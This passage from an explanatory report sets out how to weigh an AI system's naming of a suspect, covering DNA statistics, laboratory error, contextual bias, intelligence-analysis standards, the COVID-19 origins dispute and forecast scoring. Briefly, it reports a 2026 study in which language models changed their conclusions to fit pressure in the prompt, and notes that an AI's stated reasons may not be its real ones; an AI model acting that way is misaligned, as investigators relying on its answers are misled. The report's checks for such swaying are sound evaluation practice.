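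The department promised a final policy in 2020 but never issued one. The Congressional Research Service's *Advances in DNA Analysis* concludes that the interim policy still appears to be in effect. That policy binds federal agencies, as well as state and local agencies that receive the department's money for this work. In June 2026 the Senate passed the *Carla Walker Act*, which would make the ban on such arrests a condition of federal grants and require the attorney general to issue regulations within a year. The House of Representatives would also have to pass it. The same month, New York University's Policing Project warned in *New Reports Call for Urgent Guardrails on Emerging DNA Technologies* that the technique still lacked meaningful regulation.

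No comparable federal policy covers names produced by AI systems, but a police force could adopt the central rule with few changes. Officers would not arrest anyone based on the system's answer alone, and wherever a usable sample exists, a laboratory would make a direct comparison before any arrest.

### How often a stranger would match

At each place in an STR profile, a person has two counts, one from each parent. If one of the offender's counts makes up 10% of the counts at that place in the population and the other makes up 20%, the chance that an unrelated person has the same pair is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 1 in 25. The product is doubled because either parent could have supplied either count.

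The places in a standard profile vary almost independently, so the laboratory can multiply their probabilities to get the random-match probability, the chance that an unrelated person picked at random would have the same profile. Five places with a probability of 1 in 25 each give 1 in 25⁵, or about 1 in 10 million. Twenty would give about 1 in 10²⁸, but an old or damaged sample may yield results at only a few places.

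If a million men, including the suspect, are equally likely to have left the sample, the prior odds that he left it are 1 to 999,999. If he then matches at those five places, the likelihood ratio is 10 million, because the real source is certain to match and a stranger matches once in 10 million. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of about 10 to 1, or a 91% probability that the suspect is the source.

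The chance that the DNA came from somebody else is about one in 11. Saying it is one in 10 million would be the prosecutor's fallacy. In 1993 England's Court of Appeal quashed Andrew Deen's rape conviction partly because of this mistake. A forensic scientist had agreed in the witness box that the likelihood of the semen coming from any other man was one in three million, which was the probability of a random match.

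Forensic scientists can avoid the fallacy by reporting the likelihood ratio, as the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) recommends in its 2015 guideline on evaluative reporting. The scientist states at least two competing propositions, such as "the DNA came from the suspect" and "the DNA came from an unrelated man", and reports how much more probable the findings are if the first is true than if the second is. The scientist does not say how probable it is that the suspect is the source, because that also depends on the prior odds, and the scientist has no special knowledge of alibis or motives.

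The interpretation part of ISO 21043, an international standard for forensic science, was published in 2025. It similarly distinguishes investigative opinions, which suggest explanations for detectives to pursue, from evaluative opinions, which weigh the findings under competing propositions. An AI system's answer counts as an investigative opinion, even if it is worded confidently.

### When the laboratory makes a mistake

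The random-match probability covers only coincidence. A technician can also swap two tubes or misread a weak result. Assume that the laboratory reports a match for one innocent person in 1,000. Studies that test examiners on known samples give better estimates for particular kinds of work, but the arithmetic is the same:

likelihood ratio ≈ 1 / (random-match probability + false-match error rate)

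With a random-match probability of 1 in 10 million and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1,000. A rarer profile would barely change the ratio, because nearly all false matches would come from errors. The table gives the probability that a matching suspect is the source, assuming everyone in the pool was equally likely to be the source before the test.

| Possible sources before the test | Laboratory makes no errors | Laboratory wrongly reports 1 match in 1,000 |
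|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 91% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 9% |
| 10 | More than 99.9999% | 99% |

A match from an imperfect laboratory is therefore nearly worthless as the only evidence against one man in a million, but very strong once other evidence has narrowed the possible sources to ten men. Even if there were only a 50% chance that the ten included the true source, a match would still leave about a 98% probability that the sample came from the matching man.

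The best protection against laboratory mistakes is to repeat the test with a new sample from the suspect, as detectives did when they collected DeAngelo's tissue. A second test would not reveal a mislabelled crime-scene sample, because both tests would compare the suspect's DNA with the same wrong profile. Such a mix-up was very unlikely in DeAngelo's case. DNA from Charlene Smith's body had already matched DNA from several other murders, so a single mislabelled tube could not explain the evidence.

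### Brothers and cousins

The 1 in 10 million figure applies to unrelated people. Full brothers inherit their DNA from the same two parents, so at any given place they have a 25% chance of receiving the same two copies and a 50% chance of sharing one. For the pair of counts with frequencies of 10% and 20%, a brother has about a 34% chance of matching, compared with 4% for a stranger. The chance that he matches at five such places is about 1 in 240.

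One untested brother therefore adds as much doubt as about 41,000 unrelated men. If he and the suspect were equally likely to have committed the crime before the DNA test, the match makes the suspect about 240 times as likely as his brother to have done it. With 20 places compared, a brother's chance of matching falls to about 1 in 3 billion, so a complete profile will normally tell brothers apart. Identical twins, however, have the same STR profile.

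This matters most after a genealogical search, since the candidates may be brothers or cousins. A laboratory should then report a likelihood ratio for "the DNA came from the suspect's brother" as well as for "the DNA came from a stranger", though testing the brother is usually simpler.

### Whose DNA it is and how it got there

A DNA match can be correct even if the suspect had nothing to do with the crime. In 2012 police in California charged Lukis Anderson with the murder of Raveesh Kumra because Anderson's DNA was on Kumra's fingernails. Anderson had spent the night of the murder in hospital. The paramedics who took him there went to the murder scene a few hours later and probably carried his DNA with them.

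Investigators use the chain of custody, the log of everyone who handled an item, to detect such transfers. It should begin at the scene and show when anyone opened the packaging. Laboratories also keep the DNA profiles of their own staff so they can recognise contamination, but even that can miss the source. German police spent years looking for a woman whose DNA had turned up at about 40 crime scenes in three countries. In 2009 they realised it belonged to a worker who had packed the cotton swabs used to collect the samples.

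Small or degraded samples are more vulnerable to contamination, because a trace of modern DNA can mask what is left of the old. After the murder of Meredith Kercher in Perugia in 2007, an Italian police laboratory reported her DNA on the blade of a kitchen knife from a suspect's home. *DNA and the law in Italy* describes the problems with that result: the test for blood was negative, the amount of DNA was too low for the instrument to measure, and most of the signals were weak and unbalanced. The laboratory could have repeated the analysis to see whether the same profile appeared again, but did not. Italy's highest court acquitted both defendants in 2015.

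When too little ordinary DNA survives, laboratories often test mitochondrial DNA. Each cell contains many copies of it, so it lasts longer in old bones and hair. But mothers pass it to their children almost unchanged, so everyone in the same maternal line has nearly the same sequence, and some sequences are common among unrelated people. A match therefore isn't enough to identify a suspect, though a mismatch can exclude one.

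### The "Jack the Ripper" shawl

The best-known claim to have identified Jack the Ripper, who murdered at least five women in London in 1888, relied on mitochondrial DNA. Louhelainen and Miller (2020), in *Forensic Investigation of a Shawl Linked to the "Jack the Ripper" Murders*, examined a stained silk shawl that a policeman, Amos Simpson, had supposedly taken from where Catherine Eddowes died. They took DNA from stains they believed to be blood and semen. DNA from the supposed blood matched a descendant of Eddowes's maternal line. DNA from the supposed semen matched a maternal relative of Aaron Kosminski, a main police suspect, apart from two blocks of the sequence that they could not determine with confidence.

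The paper reports that 0.13% of Europeans have the victim's profile and 1.9% have the suspect's. It multiplies these to get a chance of about 1 in 40,000 of finding both on the same item. That figure is misleading as evidence against Kosminski. If Eddowes's blood really is on the shawl and another man left the other stain, only that stain has to match the suspect's profile by chance, and the probability of that is about 1 in 53. Among 100,000 men who might have left the stain, about 1,900 would match.

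The researchers also used cells from the shawl to infer appearance, and concluded that the cells came from a man with brown hair and brown eyes, like the man an eyewitness had described. This would have excluded few suspects in London in 1888.

The shawl's history is weaker still, because the main record of its origin is a letter by a relative of Simpson. Blaschke (2019), in *Jack the Ripper*, summarises the published objections of Kim Rossmo, a criminologist and former detective. Rossmo points out that no police report of the time mentions the shawl. The researchers did not establish that the stains were the victim's blood and the killer's semen, and there is no evidence of sexual activity in any of the murders. Police notes named a suspect called Kosminski without giving a first name, and the biographical records of that suspect conflict with those of Aaron Kosminski. Rossmo argues that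 the researchers started with a suspect and looked for evidence to fit.

To check for contamination, the researchers compared the results with DNA from the shawl's owner and the laboratory's staff, and found no match in the stains. Near the corners, they found the DNA of somebody who had handled the shawl. But many people had handled it over more than 120 years, and nobody could test them all.

There had also been a serious dispute over the statistics. In an earlier version of the claim, in a 2014 book by the shawl's owner, Louhelainen had treated one of the victim's variants as occurring in only about 1 person in 290,000. Other geneticists pointed out that he seemed to have misnumbered it, and that nearly all Europeans carry the correctly numbered variant. Correcting such a mistake can reduce a likelihood ratio from hundreds of thousands to about one.

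The paper showed the DNA sequences as coloured blocks to protect living relatives, so readers could not check them. After other scientists raised concerns, the authors could not supply their original data, and the Journal of Forensic Sciences (2024) attached an expression of concern to the article. A correction (2025) added a missing funding statement but did not change the findings.

Mitochondrial DNA worked much better in identifying the family of Tsar Nicholas II, whom revolutionaries shot in 1918. *Mitochondrial DNA in forensic use* describes how DNA from the Tsarina's presumed remains matched that of a living maternal relative, Britain's Prince Philip. DNA from the Tsar's presumed remains had an unusual mixture of two letters at one position. Living relatives lacked this mixture, which raised doubts until researchers exhumed his brother and found it there too. *The identification of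 the Romanovs* notes that the investigators who supported the identification had weighed the DNA evidence under two hypotheses: that the remains were the Romanovs' and that they were not. Unlike those who tested the shawl, they also had a reliable reference sample and a grave whose contents fitted a known family.

### Keeping the AI's answer from the examiner

Examiners who know whom the police suspect may see what they expect to see. This contextual bias can affect honest and experienced people. The risk is small with a clean DNA profile from one person, but greater with a mixture like the one on DeAngelo's door handle, because the examiner has to make more judgements.

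In 2011 the psychologist Itiel Dror and the geneticist Greg Hampikian studied how knowing about a case affects analysts' reading of DNA evidence, using a DNA mixture from a gang rape in Georgia. One of the attackers had named other men as part of a plea bargain. The original analysts knew this and concluded that they could not exclude one of the men he had named. Dror and Hampikian gave the same DNA data to 17 analysts at another laboratory without telling them about the case. Only one agreed with the original conclusion, while twelve excluded the man and four called the result inconclusive.

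The experiment did not randomly assign analysts to hear the story, so differences between the laboratories might explain part of the gap. The 17 also disagreed with one another, although none of them had heard the story. An earlier experiment by Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron compared examiners with their own past decisions instead of with other laboratories. Five fingerprint experts each received a pair of prints that they had declared a match about five years before. A colleague told them that it was a notorious pair that the FBI had wrongly matched. Three now said that the same prints did not match, one could not decide, and only one stood by the original decision. Five people are too few to estimate how common such reversals are.

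An eleven-page argument from an AI system could influence an examiner in the same way, especially if the system has a reputation for solving difficult cases. Laboratories can prevent this with sequential unmasking, in which examiners receive information only when they need it and record their conclusions at each stage. For a DNA mixture, the steps would be:

1. The examiner studies the crime-scene sample alone and records how many people contributed, which results are too weak to use, and which profiles could be present.
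2. The examiner receives the profiles of people whose DNA would be there innocently, such as the victim.
3. The examiner receives the suspect's profile, without his name or the reason for suspecting him, and makes the comparison.
4. Any later change to the first record carries a date and a reason.

A colleague who does not examine the evidence can keep the AI system's report and decide what the examiner needs to know. That colleague can also place the suspect's profile among those of several people who could not have been involved. If the examiner includes one of them as a possible source of the evidence, the laboratory learns that its method includes people too readily. The same precautions apply when the examiner is a second AI system, since a name in its prompt would reveal who the suspect is.

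### When no biological evidence survives

If physical evidence seems to be lost, investigators should first make sure that it is gone. The kit that identified DeAngelo was in a county coroner's freezer, and detectives who asked only the police would have missed it. Hospitals keep microscope slides, courts keep exhibits, and old envelopes may have saliva under the stamp. If the same offender probably committed another crime, evidence from that scene may still exist. If the suspect is dead, his relatives may agree to give samples, or a hospital may have stored his tissue.

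Fingerprints, bullets, tool marks on locks and shoe marks can survive for decades, even when there is no DNA. Examiners find it harder to give a random-match probability for these than for DNA, because they have less data on how often different people, guns or tools would leave similar marks. Such evidence can still exclude a suspect convincingly. For example, a bullet of the wrong calibre can't have come from his gun.

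Documents can do the same, as when the job book placed Peter Lorne ninety miles from Margaret Hale's shop. An AI system's theory could also gain support if it correctly predicts where a hidden object is, such as a ring the killer took from the victim, provided nobody had already mentioned the location.

In the Hale case, nobody took swabs in 1986 and a flood later destroyed her clothes, but the team still has a photograph of the fingerprint in her blood. The team sends the photograph to an examiner who has not read the AI system's report. The examiner marks the usable details before seeing anyone's prints, then receives ten numbered sets of prints. One set is Lorne's, one comes from the neighbour's old army record, and eight belong to people with no connection to the shop.

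The examiner excludes Lorne and the eight others. The team had agreed in advance that this result would refute the claim against Lorne, so it drops him as a suspect. The neighbour's card is badly smudged where the matching finger would be, so the examiner can neither identify nor exclude him. The neighbour died in 2009, and the army has no second card.

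## Judging a conclusion that no available test can settle

The Hale team has run out of physical evidence. It can estimate how likely it is that the dead neighbour was the killer only by weighing testimony and documents, and it may never learn whether it weighed them well.

Intelligence analysts often have to report on what a foreign government is doing before anyone knows the truth, using partial evidence, some of which that government may have planted. Historians face a similar problem with forged letters and missing archives. Intelligence agencies have written rules for such judgements, and psychologists have tested one of the most popular methods for making them.

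### The American rules for analysts

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a badly flawed joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Partly because of that failure, Congress ordered regular reviews of how analysts reason and express uncertainty. The rules for analysts are now in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies.

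Several of the directive's nine "tradecraft standards" would suit an AI system's report equally well. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including each source's access, motives and possible bias, and the risk of deception. They must separate information from assumptions and judgements, and explain what would follow if a key assumption were wrong. In the Hale case, "the neighbour's wife lied" is an assumption, even if it sounds natural in an argument. Analysts must also assess plausible alternatives and name the observations that would make each one more or less likely.

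The directive fixes the meaning of the words analysts use for probability:

| Probability | Permitted terms |
|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance, remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely, improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely, probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely, highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain, nearly certain |

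Vague words have caused serious misunderstandings. In 1961 American military planners thought the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success, but in their report to President Kennedy they wrote only that it had "a fair chance". The general responsible for the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence reflects the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate. An analyst can have high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but low confidence in a 50% estimate for an event about which almost nothing is known. One good document could change the second estimate a lot. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers might confuse the two.

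Researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024) argue that this has not worked. Agencies define the levels differently and seem to choose "moderate" by default, and the factors that matter for confidence matter equally for probability. In their example, an analyst writes that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, then adds that confidence in this judgement is low. The researchers call this nonsensical, and it is hard to see how poor evidence could justify near certainty. If an AI system gives a name with "high confidence", a checker should ask for a probability and, separately, for the evidence that would change it most.

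### Comparing hypotheses in a matrix

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that fits. The steps are roughly these:

1. List every plausible hypothesis, including those nobody favours.
2. List the evidence, including things that should have turned up and did not.
3. Take each item in turn and mark whether it is consistent (C) or inconsistent (I) with each hypothesis.
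4. Set aside the items that fit every hypothesis equally well.
5. Favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it.
6. Find the few items on which the result depends, and ask whether they could be mistaken or planted.
7. Report the rival hypotheses too, with the observations that would change the ranking.

Suppose the Hale team compares the neighbour with a burglar and with a former shop assistant, also dead, who had kept a key.

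| Evidence | Neighbour | Former assistant | Burglar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The killer was in the shop after closing time | C | C | C |
| The locked door was undamaged | C | C | I |
| Nothing was missing from the till or the drugs cabinet | C | C | I |
| The neighbour's wife said he was at home | I | C | C |
| A colleague said the assistant was at work in another town | C | I | C |

The first row fits everyone, so the team drops it. The burglar has two items against him. The neighbour and the assistant have one each, so they are tied on a simple count.

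But the assistant's alibi is stronger than the neighbour's. Suppose an innocent man's wife would give this alibi 90% of the time and a guilty man's wife 45% of the time. The neighbour's alibi then has a likelihood ratio of 1/2 for his guilt, so it halves the odds that he is guilty. A colleague with no reason to lie might vouch for an innocent assistant 90% of the time and for a guilty one only 5% of the time, a ratio of 1/18. If the two men were equally likely suspects before, the neighbour is now nine times as likely as the assistant to be the killer. The letters in the matrix don't show this difference, and the matrix has no place for the prior odds.

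### Whether the method improves judgement

American and British handbooks recommend ACH, but it has done poorly in experiments. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to work with or without ACH on a problem with a known probabilistic answer. The analysts trained in ACH did not follow all of its steps. There was mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate. They also used base rates less, which are the starting point for prior odds.

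*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), an earlier paper on the same experiment, found that the untrained group was slightly more accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts, helped far more than the method did, reducing the error by 61%.

The two papers used the same participants, so they count as one test. In a second test, Karvetski and Mandel (2020, *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*) gave 227 people evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work, and again found no advantage for ACH.

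These were short exercises, and a matrix may be more useful in an inquiry that lasts for months and passes between several people. It records which rival explanations somebody considered and what counted against them. That record makes a matrix worth requesting from an AI system, though the experiments give no reason to trust the ranking at the bottom.

Researchers have begun to test AI systems on the same kind of work. *Before the Action* (2026) gave 15 language models 988 cases and asked for hypotheses, with and without a library of 12 structured techniques that included ACH. The researchers scored the hypotheses partly by comparing them with one another, and checked the scores against human annotators' preferences. This evaluation suits the first step of the method, where an AI system can suggest rival hypotheses that a tired analyst would miss, but people's preferences are much weaker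 evidence about which hypothesis is true.

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested fourteen leading models on invented data sets with known answers, sometimes with neutral instructions and sometimes with pressure towards a particular conclusion. The models most likely to be right under neutral instructions were often the most likely to change their conclusions under pressure. A team that picks the most accurate model for a hard case may therefore also pick one that is easily swayed. The Hale prompt's hint about "the tradesmen" was pressure of this kind. An easy check is to run the same file several times with hints in different directions and see whether the answer changes to match them.

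### Evidence that somebody may have planted

Suppose an archive contains a memo describing a secret plot. Such a memo had a 50% chance of surviving if the plot was real, and a 10% chance of being forged and planted by a hostile service if it was not. The memo's likelihood ratio is then 5, however detailed the text is, because a good forger would supply convincing details. The possibility of forgery limits how strongly the memo supports the claim that the plot was real, much as the laboratory's error rate limited the value of a DNA match.

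Agreement between documents helps only if the same person could not have forged them all. In 1983 the German magazine *Stern* published diaries supposedly written by Adolf Hitler. Handwriting experts had found that they matched other samples attributed to him, but some of those samples came from the same forger, Konrad Kujau. Kujau had controlled the handwriting and the contents but overlooked the materials, and Germany's federal archives then found some in the volumes that manufacturers began using only after the war.

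An AI system that reads ten thousand pages will find many documents that agree. Its users need to ask who could have written or altered each one, and what a forger would have found hard to get right. If all the evidence for a conclusion was handled by someone who wanted people to believe it, users should consider the conclusion about as likely as they did before seeing that evidence.

### Four estimates of one compound

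In early 2011 CIA analysts suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They had followed a courier there and seen a tall man walking in the yard, but not his face. The lead analyst put the probability that he was bin Laden at about 95%. Others said 80% or 60%, and a team assigned to look for weaknesses in the case said about 40%. President Obama called it a coin toss and ordered the raid.

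The figures from 40% to 95% were separate estimates of the probability that bin Laden was there, not a margin of error. The President needed one probability to set against the risks of a raid. If he had no reason to trust one analyst over another, the average of the four figures, about 69%, was a reasonable choice. If he had to decide at once, widely spread estimates averaging 69% would justify the same decision as four estimates of exactly 69%.

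The spread of estimates matters more when there is time to find out why the analysts disagree. One analyst may know something the others don't, and that estimate would then deserve more weight. Or they may all have the same facts but disagree about how often a courier lives like that for some other reason, which someone could investigate. The sceptical team's assignment may also have lowered its estimate.

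How to combine analysts' estimates also depends on whether they used the same evidence. If two people start from even odds and each reaches 70% from separate evidence, multiplying their likelihood ratios gives about 84%. If they both read the same file, the combined estimate is still 70%. Four runs of one AI system on one file are closer to two people reading the same file, so their agreement does little to rule out an error that comes from the file or the system's training.

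Bin Laden was in the compound. This does not show that 95% was the right estimate, since events with a 40% chance happen often.

### The origin of COVID-19

The origin of the COVID-19 pandemic is a similar unresolved question. Either the virus passed naturally from an infected animal to people, or the first infection came from an accident connected with laboratory research, probably at the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

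In 2021 President Biden gave U.S. intelligence agencies 90 days to study the origin of COVID-19. Their *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* reports that four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint assessments, favoured a natural origin with low confidence. One agency favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and analysts at three others could not agree.

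The wording broke the directive's rule by putting the confidence level and "most likely" in one sentence. "Most likely" is also not one of the permitted terms. It shows which explanation an agency preferred, but the agency might have considered that explanation 51% or 90% likely.

During the study, analysts from across the agencies spent two days on an ACH exercise. They found that most of the reporting was consistent with both hypotheses, and they judged the inconsistent reporting not credible. Almost every row of the matrix was therefore like the one the Hale team dropped. For example, ODNI (2023) concluded that reports that several Wuhan researchers had fallen ill in autumn 2019 neither supported nor refuted either hypothesis, because many ordinary illnesses could explain the symptoms and some of the symptoms did not fit COVID-19.

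Because so little evidence separated the hypotheses, the agencies relied heavily on general considerations. Agencies that favoured a natural origin pointed to earlier outbreaks that had come from animals, and to the many hunters, farmers and traders who handle wildlife. They also thought the institute's behaviour in early 2020 showed that it had not known about the virus. Agencies that favoured a laboratory origin pointed to the risks of coronavirus research, poor safety precautions, and the fact that the first recorded clusters were all in Wuhan. Many of these arguments are about prior odds, so two competent agencies could read the same secret reports and still disagree.

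By 2023 the Department of Energy had joined the FBI in favouring a laboratory incident, though for different reasons. ProPublica reports that the Department of Energy had low confidence and the FBI moderate confidence. In January 2025 the CIA, previously undecided, also favoured a laboratory incident. Fortune (2025) reports that the agency had low confidence in this conclusion and no new intelligence. Analysts may have good reasons to change their minds about old evidence, but an outsider should not count the change as new evidence.

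A National Intelligence Council memo from the same month contains the latest published breakdown of the agencies' views. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*, the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory-related origin, while four other agencies and the Council still favoured a natural one. All of them considered both origins plausible.

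ODNI's leadership has since gone much further. On 18 June 2026, shortly before Director Tulsi Gabbard left office, it issued a statement titled *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. It treats the laboratory leak as fact and accuses Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious disease institute, of manipulating the agencies' assessments. IBTimes UK's *Tulsi Gabbard Spends Her Final Hours as Spy Chief Accusing Fauci* (2026) notes that the science is far less settled than the headline suggests. One of the released documents, a 2020 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, argued that the Wuhan institute had the capabilities and research needed for a leak. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*, the report did not conclude that one had happened.

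Outside the United States, the World Health Organization's expert group said in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured a natural origin. The group could not rule out a leak because China had not supplied the information it had requested. The American records are also still in dispute. *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, November 2026) reports a retired officer's argument that ODNI could release more of them.

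According to the 2021 assessment, settling the matter would require investigators to trace the path of the first natural infection, or to show that a Wuhan laboratory had the virus or a very close ancestor before the outbreak. Such an ancestor would probably be more than 99% similar to the virus, but the closest relative listed in the 2023 report is 96.8% similar. Until investigators find either kind of evidence, a reader should be wary of any very high probability on either side.

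### A debate for $100,000

Rootclaim, a company founded by the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf, tries to answer disputed questions by multiplying likelihood ratios. It had concluded that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on the company's conclusions. If the truth was unlikely to emerge on its own, the two sides would debate on video before judges they had both accepted. In *Practically-A-Book Review*, Scott Alexander describes how Peter Miller, a little-known commenter on his blog, took up the bet and argued for a natural origin.

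The debate had three rounds. Ten days before each round, the sides shared their slides, and the judges sent written questions, which the sides answered before they met. Each side then spoke for about 90 minutes and took questions. The second round dealt with the virus's genes, and Yuri Deigin, another supporter of the laboratory theory, spoke for Rootclaim. In February 2024 both judges decided for a natural origin, so Miller won.

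This debate was far more thorough than most public arguments. Each side had time to find the other's mistakes, and the judges could press both sides on details. But the verdict shows which case persuaded the two judges, and because they watched the same debate, their agreement does not count as two independent findings. A better-prepared debater can also win with a weaker case, which is a concern in debates between AI systems too.

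Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results*, objects to how the judges handled the numbers, arguing that Rootclaim had deliberately used cautious figures while Miller had used extreme ones, so judges who could not decide between them would end up at "some average of the two". The arithmetic is right. If one side claims 1,000 to 1 for a natural origin and the other claims 3 to 1 for a leak, the geometric mean is about 18 to 1 for a natural origin, so the more extreme side wins even if the judges find both equally credible.

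The judges may not have done this, since they could also have found Miller's arguments better. In *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander writes that Miller's most extreme odds were a joke, and apologises for presenting them badly. A judge can avoid the problem by estimating how probable each fact would be under each hypothesis before seeing either side's figures.

### Counting the same evidence twice

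Two careful people can agree about every piece of evidence and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about which pieces overlap. The correct way to combine two facts, A and B, under a hypothesis H is

P(A and B | H) = P(A | H) × P(B | A, H)

The last term is the probability of B *given that A has happened*. Analysts who treat the facts as independent leave out that condition.

Many of the first known patients had worked at or visited the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan, early patients without a known link to it tended to live nearby, and swabs from its stalls contained traces of the virus. The outbreak also began in the city where the Wuhan institute does major coronavirus research. The institute's staff collected bat viruses from the region where close relatives of the virus live, and they did some experiments under weak safety precautions.

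Suppose two analysts start from even odds and agree that each fact, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of the side it supports. These figures are invented to show the effect.

| | Market facts | Laboratory facts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst | Independent: 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 | Overlapping: about 10 | 100 to 1 for a natural origin |
| Second analyst | Overlapping: about 10 | Independent: 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 | 100 to 1 for a laboratory origin |

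Their results differ by a factor of 10,000. Each has noticed the overlap on the other side and missed it on their own.

The facts within each set overlap. A large outbreak at the market would leave patients and traces of the virus in and around it, whether an animal or an infected visitor started it. According to the 2021 assessment, a link to the market was also part of the early definition of a case, so doctors were more likely to find patients who had one. On the laboratory side, almost any laboratory with a major coronavirus programme would have collected bat viruses, so the collection adds little evidence once the programme is known.

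A checker can ask the solver to group facts that might share a cause and give one likelihood ratio for each group. This is especially important with an AI system, which can list fifty supporting facts as easily as five. If each has a ratio of only 1.3, treating all fifty as independent gives odds of about 500,000 to 1.

### Scoring analysts on questions that resolve

Nobody can mark an analyst's answer on the origin of COVID-19, but the same analyst may have answered hundreds of questions that time has settled. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it did not. For a forecast of 90%:

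- the event happens: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- the event does not happen: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

The scores are then averaged over many forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The lead analyst on the Abbottabad compound would have scored 0.0025 and the sceptical team 0.36. But a single question can't show who is the better judge, because a wildly overconfident analyst would also have scored well on it.

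A good score requires both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster could say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

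*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. Calibration and discrimination were very good, and senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. When the analysts erred, they tended to be underconfident, especially on harder questions. One forecast, quoted in Policy Options, gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

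Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 world events over two years and found that the better forecasters tended to stay better. A good record is therefore a reason to listen to a person or an AI system on a question that will never be resolved.

It is a limited reason, because forecasting questions differ from the question of who killed Margaret Hale. Analysts who forecast the next six months soon find out whether they were right, so they can learn from their mistakes. Many of their forecasts are also about whether something unusual will happen, and they can do well by expecting things to stay the same, which doesn't help in deciding which of two dead men killed her.

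Questions may also stay open for reasons that make them harder than the ones already scored. For example, a government may have destroyed the relevant documents, or someone may have forged them. An analyst whose 80% judgements come true 80% of the time on ordinary questions might be right only half the time when somebody has arranged the evidence to mislead. The Brier score would not reflect this, because nobody can score those answers.

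## Measuring the AI on cases whose answers are known

The Hale team can't score the AI system's answer, but it can give the system the files of murders that police have already solved and count how often it names the right person. If the system is often wrong about solved murders, the team has little reason to trust it on an unsolved one. Forensic scientists have had to test themselves in the same way. Fingerprint examiners had testified in court for about a hundred years before a large study measured how often they were wrong.

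### Why examiners had to measure their errors

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed the methods that compare a mark from a crime scene with a sample from a suspect, such as the comparison of fingerprints, bullets, shoe prints and bite marks. DNA testing had already exposed serious mistakes. When the FBI used DNA to recheck hairs that its examiners had matched under a microscope, it found that 11% of the matches were between different people. Yet some expert witnesses had told juries that they were "100 percent certain", or that their error rate was zero.

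PCAST concluded that an examiner's claim of a match is scientifically meaningless until somebody has measured how often the method is wrong. Experience, certificates and agreement among practitioners can't replace that measurement. As with DNA tests, the error rate limits the likelihood ratio. If one in 50 comparisons between different people gives a false match, the ratio can't exceed 50. PCAST also wanted evidence that the particular examiner could use the method reliably and had done so in the case at hand.

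For methods that depend on human judgement, PCAST recommended black-box studies, in which many examiners judge many pairs of samples and the researchers know which pairs match. The National Institute of Justice says these studies measure the accuracy of examiners' conclusions without considering how they reached them. They also suit AI systems, because the reasons an AI gives for its answer may not be the real ones.

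Prosecutors were less enthusiastic. The National District Attorneys Association (2016) wrote to President Obama that it had substantial concerns about the report's logic.

### Six mistakes in four thousand comparisons

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) is the best-known black-box study and is older than the PCAST report. It tested 169 fingerprint examiners, mostly experienced volunteers. Each received about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744 pairs, 520 from the same finger and 224 from different people. To make the 224 pairs difficult, the researchers searched an FBI database of 58 million people for prints that looked alike. The examiners first decided whether the crime-scene print was usable, then chose between identification, exclusion and inconclusive. They could not go back to earlier pairs.

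In 4,083 comparisons of usable prints from different people, the examiners made six false identifications, a rate of about 0.1%. No two examiners made the same false identification, so a second examiner who did not know the first one's answer would probably have caught all six. False exclusions were far more common, at 7.5%, and 85% of the examiners made at least one. Most of the examiners had said they were unaware of making this mistake since their training.

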